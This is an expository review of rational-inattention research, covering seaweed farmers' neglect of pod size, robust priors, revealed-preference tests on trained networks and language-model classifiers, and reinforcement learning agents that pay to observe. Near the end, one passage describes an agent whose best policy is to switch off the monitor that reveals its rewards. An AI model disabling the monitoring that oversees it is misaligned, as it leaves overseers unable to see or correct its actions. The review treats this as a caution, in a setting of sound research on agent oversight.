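An agent that doesn't know what is worth noticing can lose far more than it saves on attention. In the standard theory, an agent loses no more by ignoring something than it saves on attention. At κ = 3, for example, the hazard agent loses 0.10 by never looking, compared with having perfect information, but it would lose 0.17 to the attention that perfect information requires. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, prove that this limit does not hold when agents must learn from experience what to attend to. A farmer who wrongly doubts that some input matters can lose any amount by ignoring it, even if tracking it would take very little effort.

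Hanna and colleagues tested the idea with seaweed farmers on Nusa Penida in Indonesia, who had grown the crop for 18 years on average. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. Of the 489 farmers surveyed, only 1% couldn't state the typical distance between their lines, but 86% couldn't state the typical size of their pods, and 87% wouldn't guess what the best size might be.

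The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers. For 65 of them, the farmer cut pods as usual and the team sorted these into small, medium and large before planting. For the other 52, the team planted pods of set weights and also compared two spacings. Nearly all the farmers had an opinion about spacing, and they already had it about right, since 15 cm was best for 80% of them and most used roughly that. But the trials suggest they could have earned more by changing pod size. In the sorted plots, the median farmer's estimated income gain was 7% for moving from their average size to the best of the three, and 23% for moving from the worst to the best. In the plots with set weights, the estimated gain over the farmer's average size was 38%. These figures come from trial yields and assume that seaweed prices stay the same, and Hanna and colleagues didn't measure income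 afterwards.

For years the farmers had grown pods of widely varying sizes and harvested the results, in effect running the same experiment by accident. They also helped with the trials and could see all the raw data. Yet after the trials, participants' pod sizes hadn't changed significantly compared with a control group's. The team then gave each participant a simple table of returns from their own plot and talked through which size had done best. About two months later, participants' pods, which had started at an average of 106 grams, were some 7 grams larger than the control group's after allowing for earlier differences. The share who reported changing their technique rose by 16 percentage points relative to the control group, where 11% reported a change.

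The evidence that farmers overlooked pod size is stronger than the evidence about what changed their minds. The 7-gram effect is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the analysis compares each farmer with themselves over time (p = 0.14). The difference between the effects before and after the table is clearer (p = 0.003, or 0.015 in the comparison within farmers). Some farmers learned that smaller pods would do better, so the average may understate the response.

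The table also came with a recommendation, so farmers may simply have followed advice. Hanna and colleagues doubt this, because only about 10% of farmers had said beforehand that they would change their methods on advice from the government or a charity, while about 40% said they would after seeing results from other plots. Inattention may also not be the only problem, since the larger gains in the plots with set weights suggest that some farmers had never tried their best size.

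### Agents that doubt their prior

If a wrong prior can blind an agent, one remedy is to build an agent that doesn't fully trust its prior. Hansen, Miao and Xing, in *Robust inattentive discrete choice* (2025), work out what such an agent would attend to. It chooses its plan as if an opponent will then pick the prior that hurts it most. The opponent minimises

expected payoff − κ × information processed + η × distance from the original prior,

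and the agent chooses the plan that makes this minimum as large as possible. The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. A high η means the agent trusts its prior, because the opponent can't move far from it, and a low η means the agent doubts it.

The solution keeps the choice rule from the standard theory but replaces the prior μ(ω) with a worst-case prior proportional to

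μ(ω) exp[−ρ(ω)/η],

where ρ(ω) is the agent's net gain in state ω, as before. The agent gives extra weight to states in which it does badly. Hansen and colleagues stress that the worst-case prior is a device for finding a cautious plan, and doesn't describe what the agent believes.

In the original hazard example, an agent at κ = 5 that trusts its prior never looks. It would start looking if it thought the hazard's probability was above 2.8%, or if it doubted its prior enough that η fell below about 10.7. At η = 5, the agent plans as if the probability were 4.8%, catches about half the hazards, and stops needlessly in 10% of safe cases. If the hazard does occur 1% of the time, this caution lowers the agent's average payoff from 0.89 to 0.84, before subtracting the cost of information. But it raises the average payoff of an overseer who loses 50 from each missed hazard from 0.49 to 0.64, so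 doubt about the prior can partly make up for a penalty that is too low.

Doubt also widens the set of actions that an agent considers. The repair agent described earlier, with five suspect components, ignored the two least likely to be faulty. By Hansen and colleagues' formula, it starts considering the component with a 9% chance of being faulty once η falls below about 9.3, and the one with a 1% chance only once η falls below about 0.22. So mild doubt is enough to make the agent consider an option that was close to the threshold, but it takes much more doubt to make it consider a remote possibility.

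Risk aversion can have the opposite effect from doubt about the prior. Hansen and colleagues compare the two in a choice between a safe investment and two risky ones that pay off in different states. As the agent doubts its prior more, it chooses the risky investment that initially looked worse more often, and it keeps gathering information to decide between the two risky investments. With enough risk aversion and a fixed penalty per unit of attention, it always chooses the safe investment and gathers no information.

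This kind of doubt can't fix every blind spot. The worst-case prior multiplies each original probability by some factor, so a state that started at zero stays at zero. The cold patient, who is certain how often untreated colds clear up quickly, would remain certain. The agent also prepares only for states that are bad for itself. If it earns 1 from proceeding whether or not there is a hazard, and only the overseer suffers, then ρ is the same in both states and the prior doesn't change.

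An agent that doubts its prior is also harder to study from outside. Economists often test for costly attention by checking an agent's choices against a prior they assume the agent shares. Hansen and colleagues show that a doubting agent may pass or fail two of the standard tests.

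## Testing for costly attention in the choices of trained models

Nobody can directly observe how costly attention is for a trained network. Economists cannot observe this in people either, so they study mistakes instead. If attention is costly, an agent should make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and its mistakes should be consistent with one another in ways that a confused agent's need not be.

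### What mistakes reveal

The method needs a record of what the agent did and what was true at the time, which economists call state-dependent choice data. For each decision problem, the analyst tabulates P(a,ω), how often the agent took action a while the state was ω. The analyst never sees the agent's signals, but an agent that nearly always stops when there is a hazard and rarely stops otherwise must have known something about the hazard.

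The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that costly attention can explain such data if and only if two conditions hold. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, set out both. The first, "no improving action switches", requires that for every action a the agent takes and every alternative b,

Σ P(a,ω) u(a,ω) ≥ Σ P(a,ω) u(b,ω), summed over states.

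If the agent's average payoff would rise by replacing a with b every time it chose a, it made poor use of what it knew. In the hazard example, where proceeding yields 1 when the way is safe and −10 when it isn't, proceeding is better than stopping only if the chance of a hazard is below one in eleven. If an overseer finds a hazard in 15% of the cases where the agent proceeded, the agent would have done better to stop in all of them. The effort of looking can't justify its choices, because always stopping requires no information.

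The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", is about what the agent chose to know. It compares problems with different payoffs. Write V₁(P₂) for the highest payoff the agent could get in problem 1 if it had the information that its choices reveal in problem 2. With two problems, the condition is

V₁(P₁) + V₂(P₂) ≥ V₁(P₂) + V₂(P₁).

With more problems, the same must hold for every cycle of swaps. The cost of information doesn't appear in the formula because the agent acquires the same sets of information with or without the swap, so the total cost doesn't change. If a swap would raise total payoffs, no cost function can explain why the agent didn't make it.

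For example, an agent might have to sort files into those it can delete and those it must keep, with equal numbers of each. A right decision earns 10 on a test machine and 40 on a live server, and a wrong one earns nothing. If the agent is right 90% of the time on the test machine and 80% on the server, for both kinds of file, it passes the first condition, because it would lose by reversing either decision. But one decision on each machine earns it 9 + 32 = 41 on average, and it would earn 8 + 36 = 44 if it swapped the two levels of accuracy, so it fails the second. The extra accuracy would have to cost at most 1 to be worth having on the test machine, and at least 4 to be not worth having on the server.

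If the two accuracies are reversed, so that the agent is right 80% of the time on the test machine and 90% on the server, it passes, and the extra accuracy must cost between 1 and 4. If the agent also chose the higher accuracy when a right decision earned 20, the upper limit would fall to 2. Analysts recover attention costs as a range like this one, which narrows as they observe the agent under more incentives.

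An agent can pass both conditions without being attentive. The hazard agent that always proceeds, whatever the state, passes because always proceeding is the best it can do with no information, and it has no information to swap. So the conditions can show that an agent's blind spots are consistent with costly attention, but not that the agent has no blind spots.

### Fixed or flexible capacity

The two conditions allow an agent to pay more attention when more is at stake. An agent with a fixed capacity, as in Sims's 2003 model, can only redirect the attention it has. Caplin and Martin's team derived a stricter condition for this case, "no improving switches":

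V₁(P₁) ≥ V₁(P₂), and likewise for every other pair of problems.

If capacity is fixed, the agent could have learned in either problem whatever it learned in the other, so it should never earn less than that information would have allowed. The file-sorting agent fails this condition. It is right 80% of the time on the test machine and 90% on the server, so it earns 8 on the test machine when the information it uses on the server would have earned it 9.

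People usually fail it too. In one experiment that Caplin and colleagues reanalysed, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer earned them a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% to 75%, so participants facing the lowest reward could have done better by attending as closely as they did at higher ones. The team found similar failures when people counted balls or picked out the most common shape, but no clear failure when they judged the size of an angle, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help much with that.

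### The pneumonia experiment

These tests are in some ways easier to run on trained models. An economist has to guess what a person values, but a developer chooses the loss function that a network learns to minimise, and can change it and retrain the network. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, did this with CheXNeXt, an influential network that looks for disease in chest X-rays. They trained it to detect pneumonia using a public set of 112,120 images, 1.27% of them labelled as showing pneumonia.

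The network gives each image a score a between 0 and 1. Its loss is

−β log a if the image shows pneumonia, and −(1−β) log(1−a) if it doesn't.

The weight β sets how heavily the loss counts errors on pneumonia cases. Caplin, Martin and Marx used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. The highest, roughly what the network's original developers had used, makes an error on a pneumonia case count 99 times as much as the same error on another image. The researchers trained the network 400 times at each weight and averaged the predictions to separate what it learns from the randomness of training. This took about 1,800 hours of computing.

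They first tested whether the network makes good use of what it has learned. For this loss, if the true chance of pneumonia is γ, the best score is

a = βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ).

With β at 0.99, the best score is 0.5 for an image with a 1% chance of pneumonia and about 0.92 for one with a 10% chance. Reading these scores as probabilities would greatly overstate the risk. But the network's scores followed the formula closely at every weight, so the network passes the first condition, and the researchers could invert the formula to recover the underlying probabilities.

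They then asked whether training at each weight had produced the best information for that weight. The table shows the average loss, multiplied by 100, after they adjusted each network's scores to suit the loss in that row.

| Weight in the loss being measured | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

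Training at 0.7 gives the lowest loss in every row, so even somebody who cares only about the loss at 0.99 does better with a network trained at 0.7. This contradicts the common view that training finds whatever minimises the loss among the things the network can learn. If capacity were fixed in this way, each row would have its lowest number where the training weight matches the weight being measured. Caplin and colleagues reject fixed capacity with a p-value of 0.001, using a conservative correction for multiple comparisons, but the differences are small. Training at 0.7 instead of 0.99 improves the loss at 0.99 by about 0.4%.

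Costly learning can explain the pattern if the information from training at 0.7 is also the most costly to learn. The researchers call this cost a pseudo-cost because it needn't match any real use of computing time. The network behaves as if its loss included an extra term for the cost of learning.

An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022), also recovers these costs in the same way as for the file-sorting agent. The published figures imply that, in units of 0.00001 of average loss, the information from training at 0.7 costs 2.53 to 2.55 more than the information from training at 0.9, which costs 4.5 to 9.9 more than the information from training at 0.99.

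The first of those ranges is so narrow that the data only just pass. If its lower limit had been above its upper limit, no cost function would have fitted. When the researchers resampled their images to see how much chance mattered, the second condition held exactly in only 53% of the samples. They rightly say that they can't reject costly learning, and they point out that the network could have failed the test, since any reshuffling of what it learned at the three weights would have failed. Still, the evidence against fixed capacity is much stronger than the evidence for costly learning.

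Calling the network the agent is also a little odd here, because once trained, it processes every X-ray in the same way, whatever the stakes. The choice of what to learn, if it is one, happens during training. The 2022 version suggests some mechanisms, such as code that adjusts the number of training rounds or the settings depending on how the loss is falling.

### Raising the penalty on missed cases

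The experiment suggests that weighting the loss by how bad each error is can backfire, even if missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The network trained at the highest weight learned the least useful information.

The likely reason is that the two weights add to one. Moving β from 0.7 to 0.99 raises the weight on each pneumonia image by about 40% but cuts the weight on every other image by 97%. Since nearly all the images are of the other kind, the average weight per image falls from about 0.31 to about 0.02. If learning has a hidden cost that doesn't shrink with the loss, the model has much less to gain from learning. The choice rule works the same way, since it depends only on the ratio of payoffs to κ.

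This doesn't contradict the earlier result that an agent gives more attention to a hazard when its designer penalizes it more for a miss. In that example, the larger penalty left the other payoffs unchanged. A developer could likewise raise the network's penalty for missed cases without lowering the weight on the rest, but Caplin, Martin and Marx didn't test this. This change might make little difference, because many training methods adjust for the overall size of the loss.

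Developers could also separate what the network learns from how people act on it. They would train at whichever weight yields the best information, recover the probabilities, and then set the threshold for raising an alarm according to the real harms. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, they would flag every image with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia. Caplin and colleagues suggest in the 2022 version that even a developer facing this ratio might do best to weight the two errors equally in training. That goes a bit beyond their evidence, since they compared the information learned at only three weights, all above one half.

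A heavier penalty can also make a network seem more attentive than it is. Suppose a hospital follows up every image that scores above 0.5. A network trained with the penalty set to 0.99 flags any image with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia, while one trained at 0.7 flags only images with more than a 30% chance. The first would catch many more cases, even if it were slightly worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

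### When the payoffs are unknown too

Sometimes an analyst knows neither an agent's attention costs nor its payoffs. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates an agent's goals from its behaviour, usually assuming that the agent is maximising something. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, first test that assumption, using the same two conditions, and then estimate payoffs and attention costs together. They treated groups of about 3,500 YouTube viewers as agents, and most groups' commenting fitted the theory.

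*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) applied the approach to 200 networks of five designs. The networks sorted small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each design, the paper compared 20 networks that had trained for different lengths of time. All five designs satisfied both conditions by a comfortable margin. The estimated cost of learning was highest for AlexNet, an early design, and lowest for the more recent ResNet.

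Passing means less here than in the pneumonia experiment, because the analyst can choose payoffs to fit the data. Any behaviour is consistent with an agent whose payoffs are all zero. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge this, so they measure how far the data are from failing. They also let each of the 20 networks have its own payoffs, although the networks differed only in how long they had trained. When they required all 20 to share payoffs, the networks still passed, but the average margin shrank to about a twentieth.

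Many sets of payoffs fit equally well, so the researchers report the simplest. In that set, the payoff for one network design, VGG16, is 171 for classifying a truck correctly and 1.4 for a ship, and they conclude that the network gives trucks about 100 times the priority. But when the same design was trained on a slightly different schedule, their estimates were 12 for trucks and 146 for ships. Halving the training step every 30 rounds instead of every 20 is unlikely to have reversed the network's priorities. More likely, the method can't determine them. An overseer who used it to find out which hazards a network prioritizes could get the order backwards.

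The fitted model may still be useful for prediction. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks on pictures with various amounts of added noise, fitted the model, and used it to predict accuracy at noise levels they had left out. The largest error for any class of picture was 5.9 percentage points.

### Language models as classifiers

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied these tests to language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and ChatGPT, on tasks such as detecting hate speech. They conclude that the models behave like rationally inattentive agents. In some of their agents, however, the language model only extracts features from a text, and a separate program uses those features to update probabilities and pick the best action. That program is built to satisfy the first condition, so we learn little when the whole agent satisfies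 it. They also tested language models on their own, where passing is more informative.

*Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026), a student workshop paper from a computational linguistics conference, goes further and estimates a price of attention for each model. Zhao and Abdi asked four commercial models, all since superseded, to label online comments as hate speech or not. They scrambled the words in the comments at eleven levels, from none to all. They assume that scrambling hides some of the hate speech and that the classifier follows Matějka and McKay's choice rule on whatever remains visible. They estimated the price from 400 comments at each level, and later from a larger sample of 1,000 with three mixtures of scrambling.

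| Model | Price of attention, first sample | Price of attention, larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.35–0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.59–0.60 |

Zhao and Abdi emphasise that each model's estimated attention cost changes little from one kind of scrambling to another, which would make it a property of the model and not of the noise. But the estimates change a lot between the samples. With the same mixture of scrambling, GPT-5.2's estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.35, moving from the second-lowest among the models to the lowest.

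A more basic problem with calling this number a price is that nobody varied what the models stood to gain. Zhao and Abdi set the reward for a correct label to 1 for every model, which makes the estimated price just accuracy on a different scale. On unscrambled text, for example, a price of 0.63 corresponds to 83% accuracy. The fit isn't perfect, since GPT-5.2 labeled 88.5% of those comments correctly. A model that could read more carefully but doesn't would get the same estimate as an equally accurate model that can't.

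Caplin and Dean's second condition, which concerns how attention responds to incentives, could help tell these apart. Zhao and Abdi didn't test it, arguing that it imposes no constraint when only the noise changes. They tested the first condition, and all four models passed. A natural next step would be to tell the models that some errors matter more than others and see whether their accuracy changes.

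GPT-5.2's results also show that an agent can pass the first condition while missing most of the hate speech. It labelled 11% of the hate speech as harmless with no scrambling and 79% with every word scrambled. The fully scrambled text gave it little information, and it was usually right on the rare occasions when it did report hate speech.

The accuracy figures may also be too high. Zhao and Abdi sent the comments in batches and noticed that after finding one hateful comment, a model was more likely to label others in the batch as hateful. To limit this, they grouped comments by true label, but in such a batch any spillover from one comment to the next tends to push the model towards the right answer.

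Researchers have also run choice tests on newer models, but these tests don't isolate attention. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) tests whether the choices of GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash could come from a fixed mix of preference rankings. The models chose from 8,807 menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches, and DeepSeek's choices came closer to fitting such a mix. Inattention could explain a departure, because an added option can lead an inattentive agent to take an action it had neglected. But other explanations are possible, and the task has no hidden state against which to check what the model knew.

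### The softmax comparison

All of this evidence is about behaviour. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* considers the model's internal workings instead, and argues that a transformer's attention layers solve a rational inattention problem. It suggests that this may explain why language models seem to have limits like ours.

An attention layer gives each earlier token i a score sᵢ, and converts the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

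αᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ), summed over all earlier tokens j.

Here τ is a constant that the model's designer fixes. The formula looks a lot like Matějka and McKay's choice rule, with scores in place of payoffs and τ in place of κ. The paper proves that these weights are the unique solution to a maximisation problem, in which the objective is

Σ αᵢsᵢ − τ Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ.

The mathematics is correct, but this is a different problem from Sims's. The second term, with its minus sign, is τ times the entropy of the weights, so the objective penalises any departure from equal weights, which is known as entropy regularisation. In rational inattention, the penalty applies to departures from P(a), the agent's own average behaviour, which the agent chooses as part of its plan. The attention layer's objective has no such average to choose. It also has no prior over states, because it takes one set of scores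 as given and doesn't average over other possible scores.

The result that an agent never takes some actions requires that the agent can set their starting weights, P(a), to zero, which removes them from the consideration set. Softmax, like ordinary logit, keeps the starting weights equal, so every token gets some weight. If one token in a thousand scores 10τ below all the others, its weight is still about one part in 22 million. So we can't infer from the softmax formula that a transformer will ignore some warnings completely, though it might do so for other reasons.

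The likeness also has little to do with transformers in particular. Softmax weights solve this maximisation problem for any scores, including random ones, so the proof would apply equally to an untrained model. And a network can behave as if information were costly without softmax attention. The pneumonia network and the image classifiers are all convolutional networks, an older kind without transformer attention layers.

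## Reinforcement learning agents that pay for information

Economists who test choice data have to infer an agent's cost of attention, but reinforcement learning researchers can set it themselves and count the agent's observations. Some penalize the agent for each observation, and others for each bit of information. Still others let the agent work out how much of its environment is worth learning about.

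### Paying for each observation

The agent that Bellinger and colleagues built in 2020, which chooses at each step whether to measure, maximises the costed return,

Σ γᵗ (reward − measurement cost), summed over the steps t,

where the discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The agent keeps a table with two values for each action in each state: one for acting and measuring the result, and one for acting and estimating it. It bases its estimates on a count of which states followed that action before. The researchers start the measuring values slightly higher, so the agent looks a lot at first. Each look then costs it something, and as its estimates improve, the estimating values overtake the measuring ones.

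On the frozen lake, where each measurement reduces the reward by 0.01, the trained agent measured 10.5 times in an average episode of 18.5 steps. An ordinary agent that measured at every step took 14.0 steps. The trained agent therefore took about a third more steps while making three or four fewer measurements, although the paper says that measuring less did not harm the learned policy.

The agent updates its counts only when it measures. Once it stops measuring a stretch of ice, it can't detect that the ice has changed, so it can stay wrong, like people who never track the data that would correct them. During training it makes one choice in ten at random, so it still measures such ice occasionally. An agent that stopped exploring after training would lose those occasional measurements.

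An agent can also stop measuring too early. In a noisy corridor world, agents that started with too low a value for measuring relied on their estimates before these were accurate, and ended up needing more steps and more measurements. On slippery ice, the starting value for measuring had to be 10, a thousand times the penalty for each measurement.

Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave neural networks the same choice and deducted 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 from their reward for each measurement. In one task, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps and earns 1 per step. With no deduction, it measured at every step. With any of the three positive deductions, it measured at every other step and kept the pole up for the full 200. Tripling the deduction didn't make it measure less often because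 it could remember only its last measurement and couldn't go two steps without a new one. An overseer who saw this pattern might conclude that the agent valued information highly, when its limited memory was what kept it from measuring less.

A later agent chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before looking again. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the older kind, which decides one step at a time. Their published ratios imply these shares of steps with a measurement:

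| Task | Multi-step agent | One-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 44% | 73% |
| Swinging a jointed arm above a line | 69% | 49% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 39% | 75% |

The one-step agent looked less on the arm task because it often stopped looking altogether towards the end of an episode, once it judged that it was on course for the goal. When it was wrong, it took much longer to get there, and on the landing task it risked a crash. In Pong, it stopped watching once it expected to win the point, and it generally lost if it had misjudged. The researchers compare this to playing with eyes closed. The multi-step agent always measures at the end of a run of repeated actions, which limits how long it can go without noticing a mistake.

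The multi-step agent landed the spacecraft significantly more often, but the one-step agent had a slightly higher costed reward because it spent longer in the air. In this version, the agent gets a bonus for each step on which it doesn't look, so a slow flight with few looks can score well. It receives the ordinary reward only on steps when it looks. Taken literally, that rule would mean that an agent that wasn't looking when it crashed wouldn't receive the 100-point penalty.

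More recent work has made the prices more realistic. *To Measure or Not* (2025) lets a crop-management agent choose which features of a field to measure, each at its own price, and criticises an earlier medical study for charging the same for a heart rate as for a glucose test. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025), the agent's ordinary actions determine when it next sees the state, so looking isn't a separate choice. Gao and colleagues prove that being able to measure can raise the value of the best policy even when measuring does some harm later.

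### Paying for each bit

Instead of charging for a whole observation, a designer can charge for the part of it that the agent uses. Eysenbach and colleagues do this by changing the reward at each step to

reward + κ [ln m(z′ | z, a) − ln φ(z′ | s′)].

Here z is the agent's internal summary of what it last saw, a is its action, s′ is the new state and z′ is the new summary. The function φ gives the probability of z′ after the agent sees s′, and m gives the probability the agent predicted beforehand. When the prediction is good, the two terms nearly cancel, so only surprises reduce the reward much. Training adjusts the penalty weight κ to keep the agent within its limit on bits. The same reward trains the summary, the prediction and the policy together, so the agent also learns to stay in states it can predict.

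With only 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walking robot trained this way earned a return of 3,562. A recurrent network under the same limit earned 1,978, and methods that compressed each observation separately earned about 530. In a simulated running robot, the uncompressed policy used all 50 numbers in its internal summary, while a policy limited to 0.3 bits used two. The driving agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and it avoided needing them by staying more than 30 metres back. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies that use few bits often earn less reward on their training tasks.

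Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, combine a price on information with a decision about whether to look at all. Their agent has a standard input that it always sees and a privileged input that it would rather not use, such as the output of a slow planning program or messages from other agents. It maximises

expected reward − β I(action; privileged input | standard input),

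where β is the price. A small network reads the standard input and sets the probability of looking at the privileged one. When the agent doesn't look, random noise takes the place of the missing information.

In a maze, 72% of the agent's calls to the planner came near junctions, where it had to choose a direction, and the rest came in corridors. In another task, six agents had to reach landmarks. Agents using this method listened to one another only 23% of the time and ended slightly closer to their landmarks than agents that always listened (4.72 units away, against 4.85).

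Looking selectively also helped in unfamiliar mazes. Goyal and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in two-room mazes and tested them in twelve-room mazes. The selective agent succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 49% for an agent that always saw where the goal was and 43% for one that could reveal the goal for a fixed penalty.

But this agent has to decide whether to read messages before it knows what they contain. It can learn to read them at junctions, because its standard input shows the junctions, but it can't learn that a particular message is urgent without reading it. If one of the six agents sent a warning at a random moment, and nothing in the standard input hinted at it, an agent that read messages 23% of the time would miss the warning 77% of the time.

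### Choosing what to learn

An agent may also have to decide how much to find out about how its world works, such as which of several actions pays best on average. Identifying the very best one can take more information than it is worth. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent compute an easier target, an action that is good enough. It picks the target that minimises

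information needed to identify the target + β × expected squared shortfall from the best action.

The designer sets only β. A high value makes the agent pursue the best action, and at zero the agent doesn't try to learn anything. This trade-off is a problem from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies the fewest bits needed to keep the average error within a given tolerance.

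In each round, the agent draws a set of possible worlds from its current beliefs. It then runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which also computes consideration sets, to find the probability that each action should be the target in each world. It picks one of these worlds at random, draws an action using that world's probabilities, takes it, and updates its beliefs when it sees the reward. If information is free, this becomes Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best.

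*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) shows that the agent tries fewer options as the penalty on information rises. The agent chooses among three options whose average payoffs it believes to be around −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty ranges from 0.01 to 10,000 per nat of information. Below about 0.1, the agent tries all three options. Between 0.1 and 10, it stops choosing the worst-looking option, then the middle one, until it chooses only the best-looking one.

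For these beliefs, dropping the worst-looking option loses little, even though it has about a 5% chance of being the best. An agent that knew all three payoffs would average about 1.23, compared with 1.20 if it could use only the two better-looking options and 1 if it always took the favourite. An agent that takes only the favourite also gets no new evidence about the others. It may return to them if the favourite pays less than expected, but otherwise it won't discover that one of them was better.

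Above a price of 10, the agent's choices drifted towards pure chance. Arumugam and colleagues say this is because information has become too expensive to use, but choosing at random can't be optimal. Always taking the favourite also uses no information about which world the agent is in, and it earns 1 on average instead of 0. More likely, the algorithm stopped too soon. It starts with equal weights on all the options and adjusts them more slowly as the price rises. At a price of 10,000, it would need roughly 46,000 rounds to favour the best-looking option over the next by a hundred to one.

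The tolerance for error limits the average shortfall from the best action, so it can allow an agent to ignore a rare hazard. Take the agent that loses 10 by proceeding into a hazard present 1% of the time. If it always proceeds, its average shortfall is 0.1, so a designer who tolerates that average has allowed it to ignore the hazard. The 2021 version gives more protection because it squares each shortfall before averaging. The neglected hazard then counts as 1, the same as a mistake worth 1 on every decision.

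### When the agent's model may be wrong

Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about the model can make an agent measure its environment less, even though an agent with a poor model would seem to have the most to gain from measuring.

In their simplest example, the agent ends up in either a lucky or an unlucky state. A safe action gives a reward of 0 in both, while a risky one gives 1 in the lucky state and −1 in the unlucky one. Looking to see which state it is in reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. The agent knows only an upper limit on the chance of being unlucky, and it plans as if the chance were that high. If the limit is 70%, it looks, because it expects to be lucky 30% of the time and gain 0.3 on average, which is more than the 0.2 it gives up. If the limit is 90%, it expects to gain only 0.1 from looking, so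 it takes the safe action without looking. If the true chance is 50%, it then misses an average reward of 0.3 per decision.

In Hansen, Miao and Xing's model, by contrast, the doubting agent looked more as its doubt grew. The imagined opponent in that model is penalized for moving the prior far from where it started, so some real uncertainty remains. Krale and colleagues' opponent can make the bad state seem almost certain without penalty, so the agent has little reason to check.

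Under the proposed remedy, measurement leniency, the agent still chooses its actions for the worst case but takes extra measurements whenever they would be worthwhile under a less pessimistic model, such as the average one. The expected loss is at most c/(1 − γ), where c is the penalty for each measurement. In a maze with a penalty of 0.01, the lenient agents that planned with an average or optimistic model did slightly worse than the others when conditions matched the worst case, and better when conditions were milder. In a larger drone simulation, leniency made no significant difference.

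### Rewards the agent sees only if it looks

In the 2020 experiments, the agent always saw its reward and paid only to see its position. In monitored decision problems, the reward may be hidden, although it still counts in full. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The task hasn't changed, but the agent no longer gets any feedback. If the agent could never see any reward, any policy might be the best one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes this case as hopeless.

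Optimism, a common way to make agents explore, can fail when observing rewards carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is good, so it keeps trying things until it learns otherwise. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent must press a button and take a penalty to see what coins are worth. It assumes that the small coin is worth as much as the large one, takes the small one because it is nearer, and never presses the button.

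Kazemipour and colleagues tested agents on a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake with a penalty of 10. Other cells have the same penalty, but the agent can never see it there. While a monitor is on, the agent sees the other rewards and loses 0.2 per step. An earlier algorithm kept entering the cells with the hidden penalty because its initial estimate of their value was random and nothing it observed could correct that estimate.

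The new algorithm assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. This alone would keep the agent away from places where the reward is merely hard to see, so the algorithm also sets aside some episodes for exploring them. It learned to avoid both the snake and the hidden penalties, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. It did better than the earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. However, assuming the worst also makes the agent pass up high rewards it has never seen.

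Because the rewards on this grid never change, the best policy is to switch the monitor off and head for the treasure. If a safe cell later became dangerous, an agent that had switched off its monitor would keep incurring the penalty without seeing it.

### Does compression make agents safer?

The argument for compression is that an agent that depends on fewer details has fewer ways to go wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by disturbing agents after training. When they removed observations at random, the compressed agents kept more of their reward than the alternatives. The compressed policies also coped better when they made a simulated four-legged robot heavier or its surroundings more slippery. Small deliberate disturbances flipped the robot over only if its policy used three bits or more. Goyal and colleagues' results in larger mazes also support this argument.

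In all these tests, the agent should carry on with its task despite the disturbance. None of the tests includes a warning, which would usually require the agent to stop or do something else. Good results with missing or corrupted observations therefore don't show whether a compressed agent would respond to a new observation that mattered.

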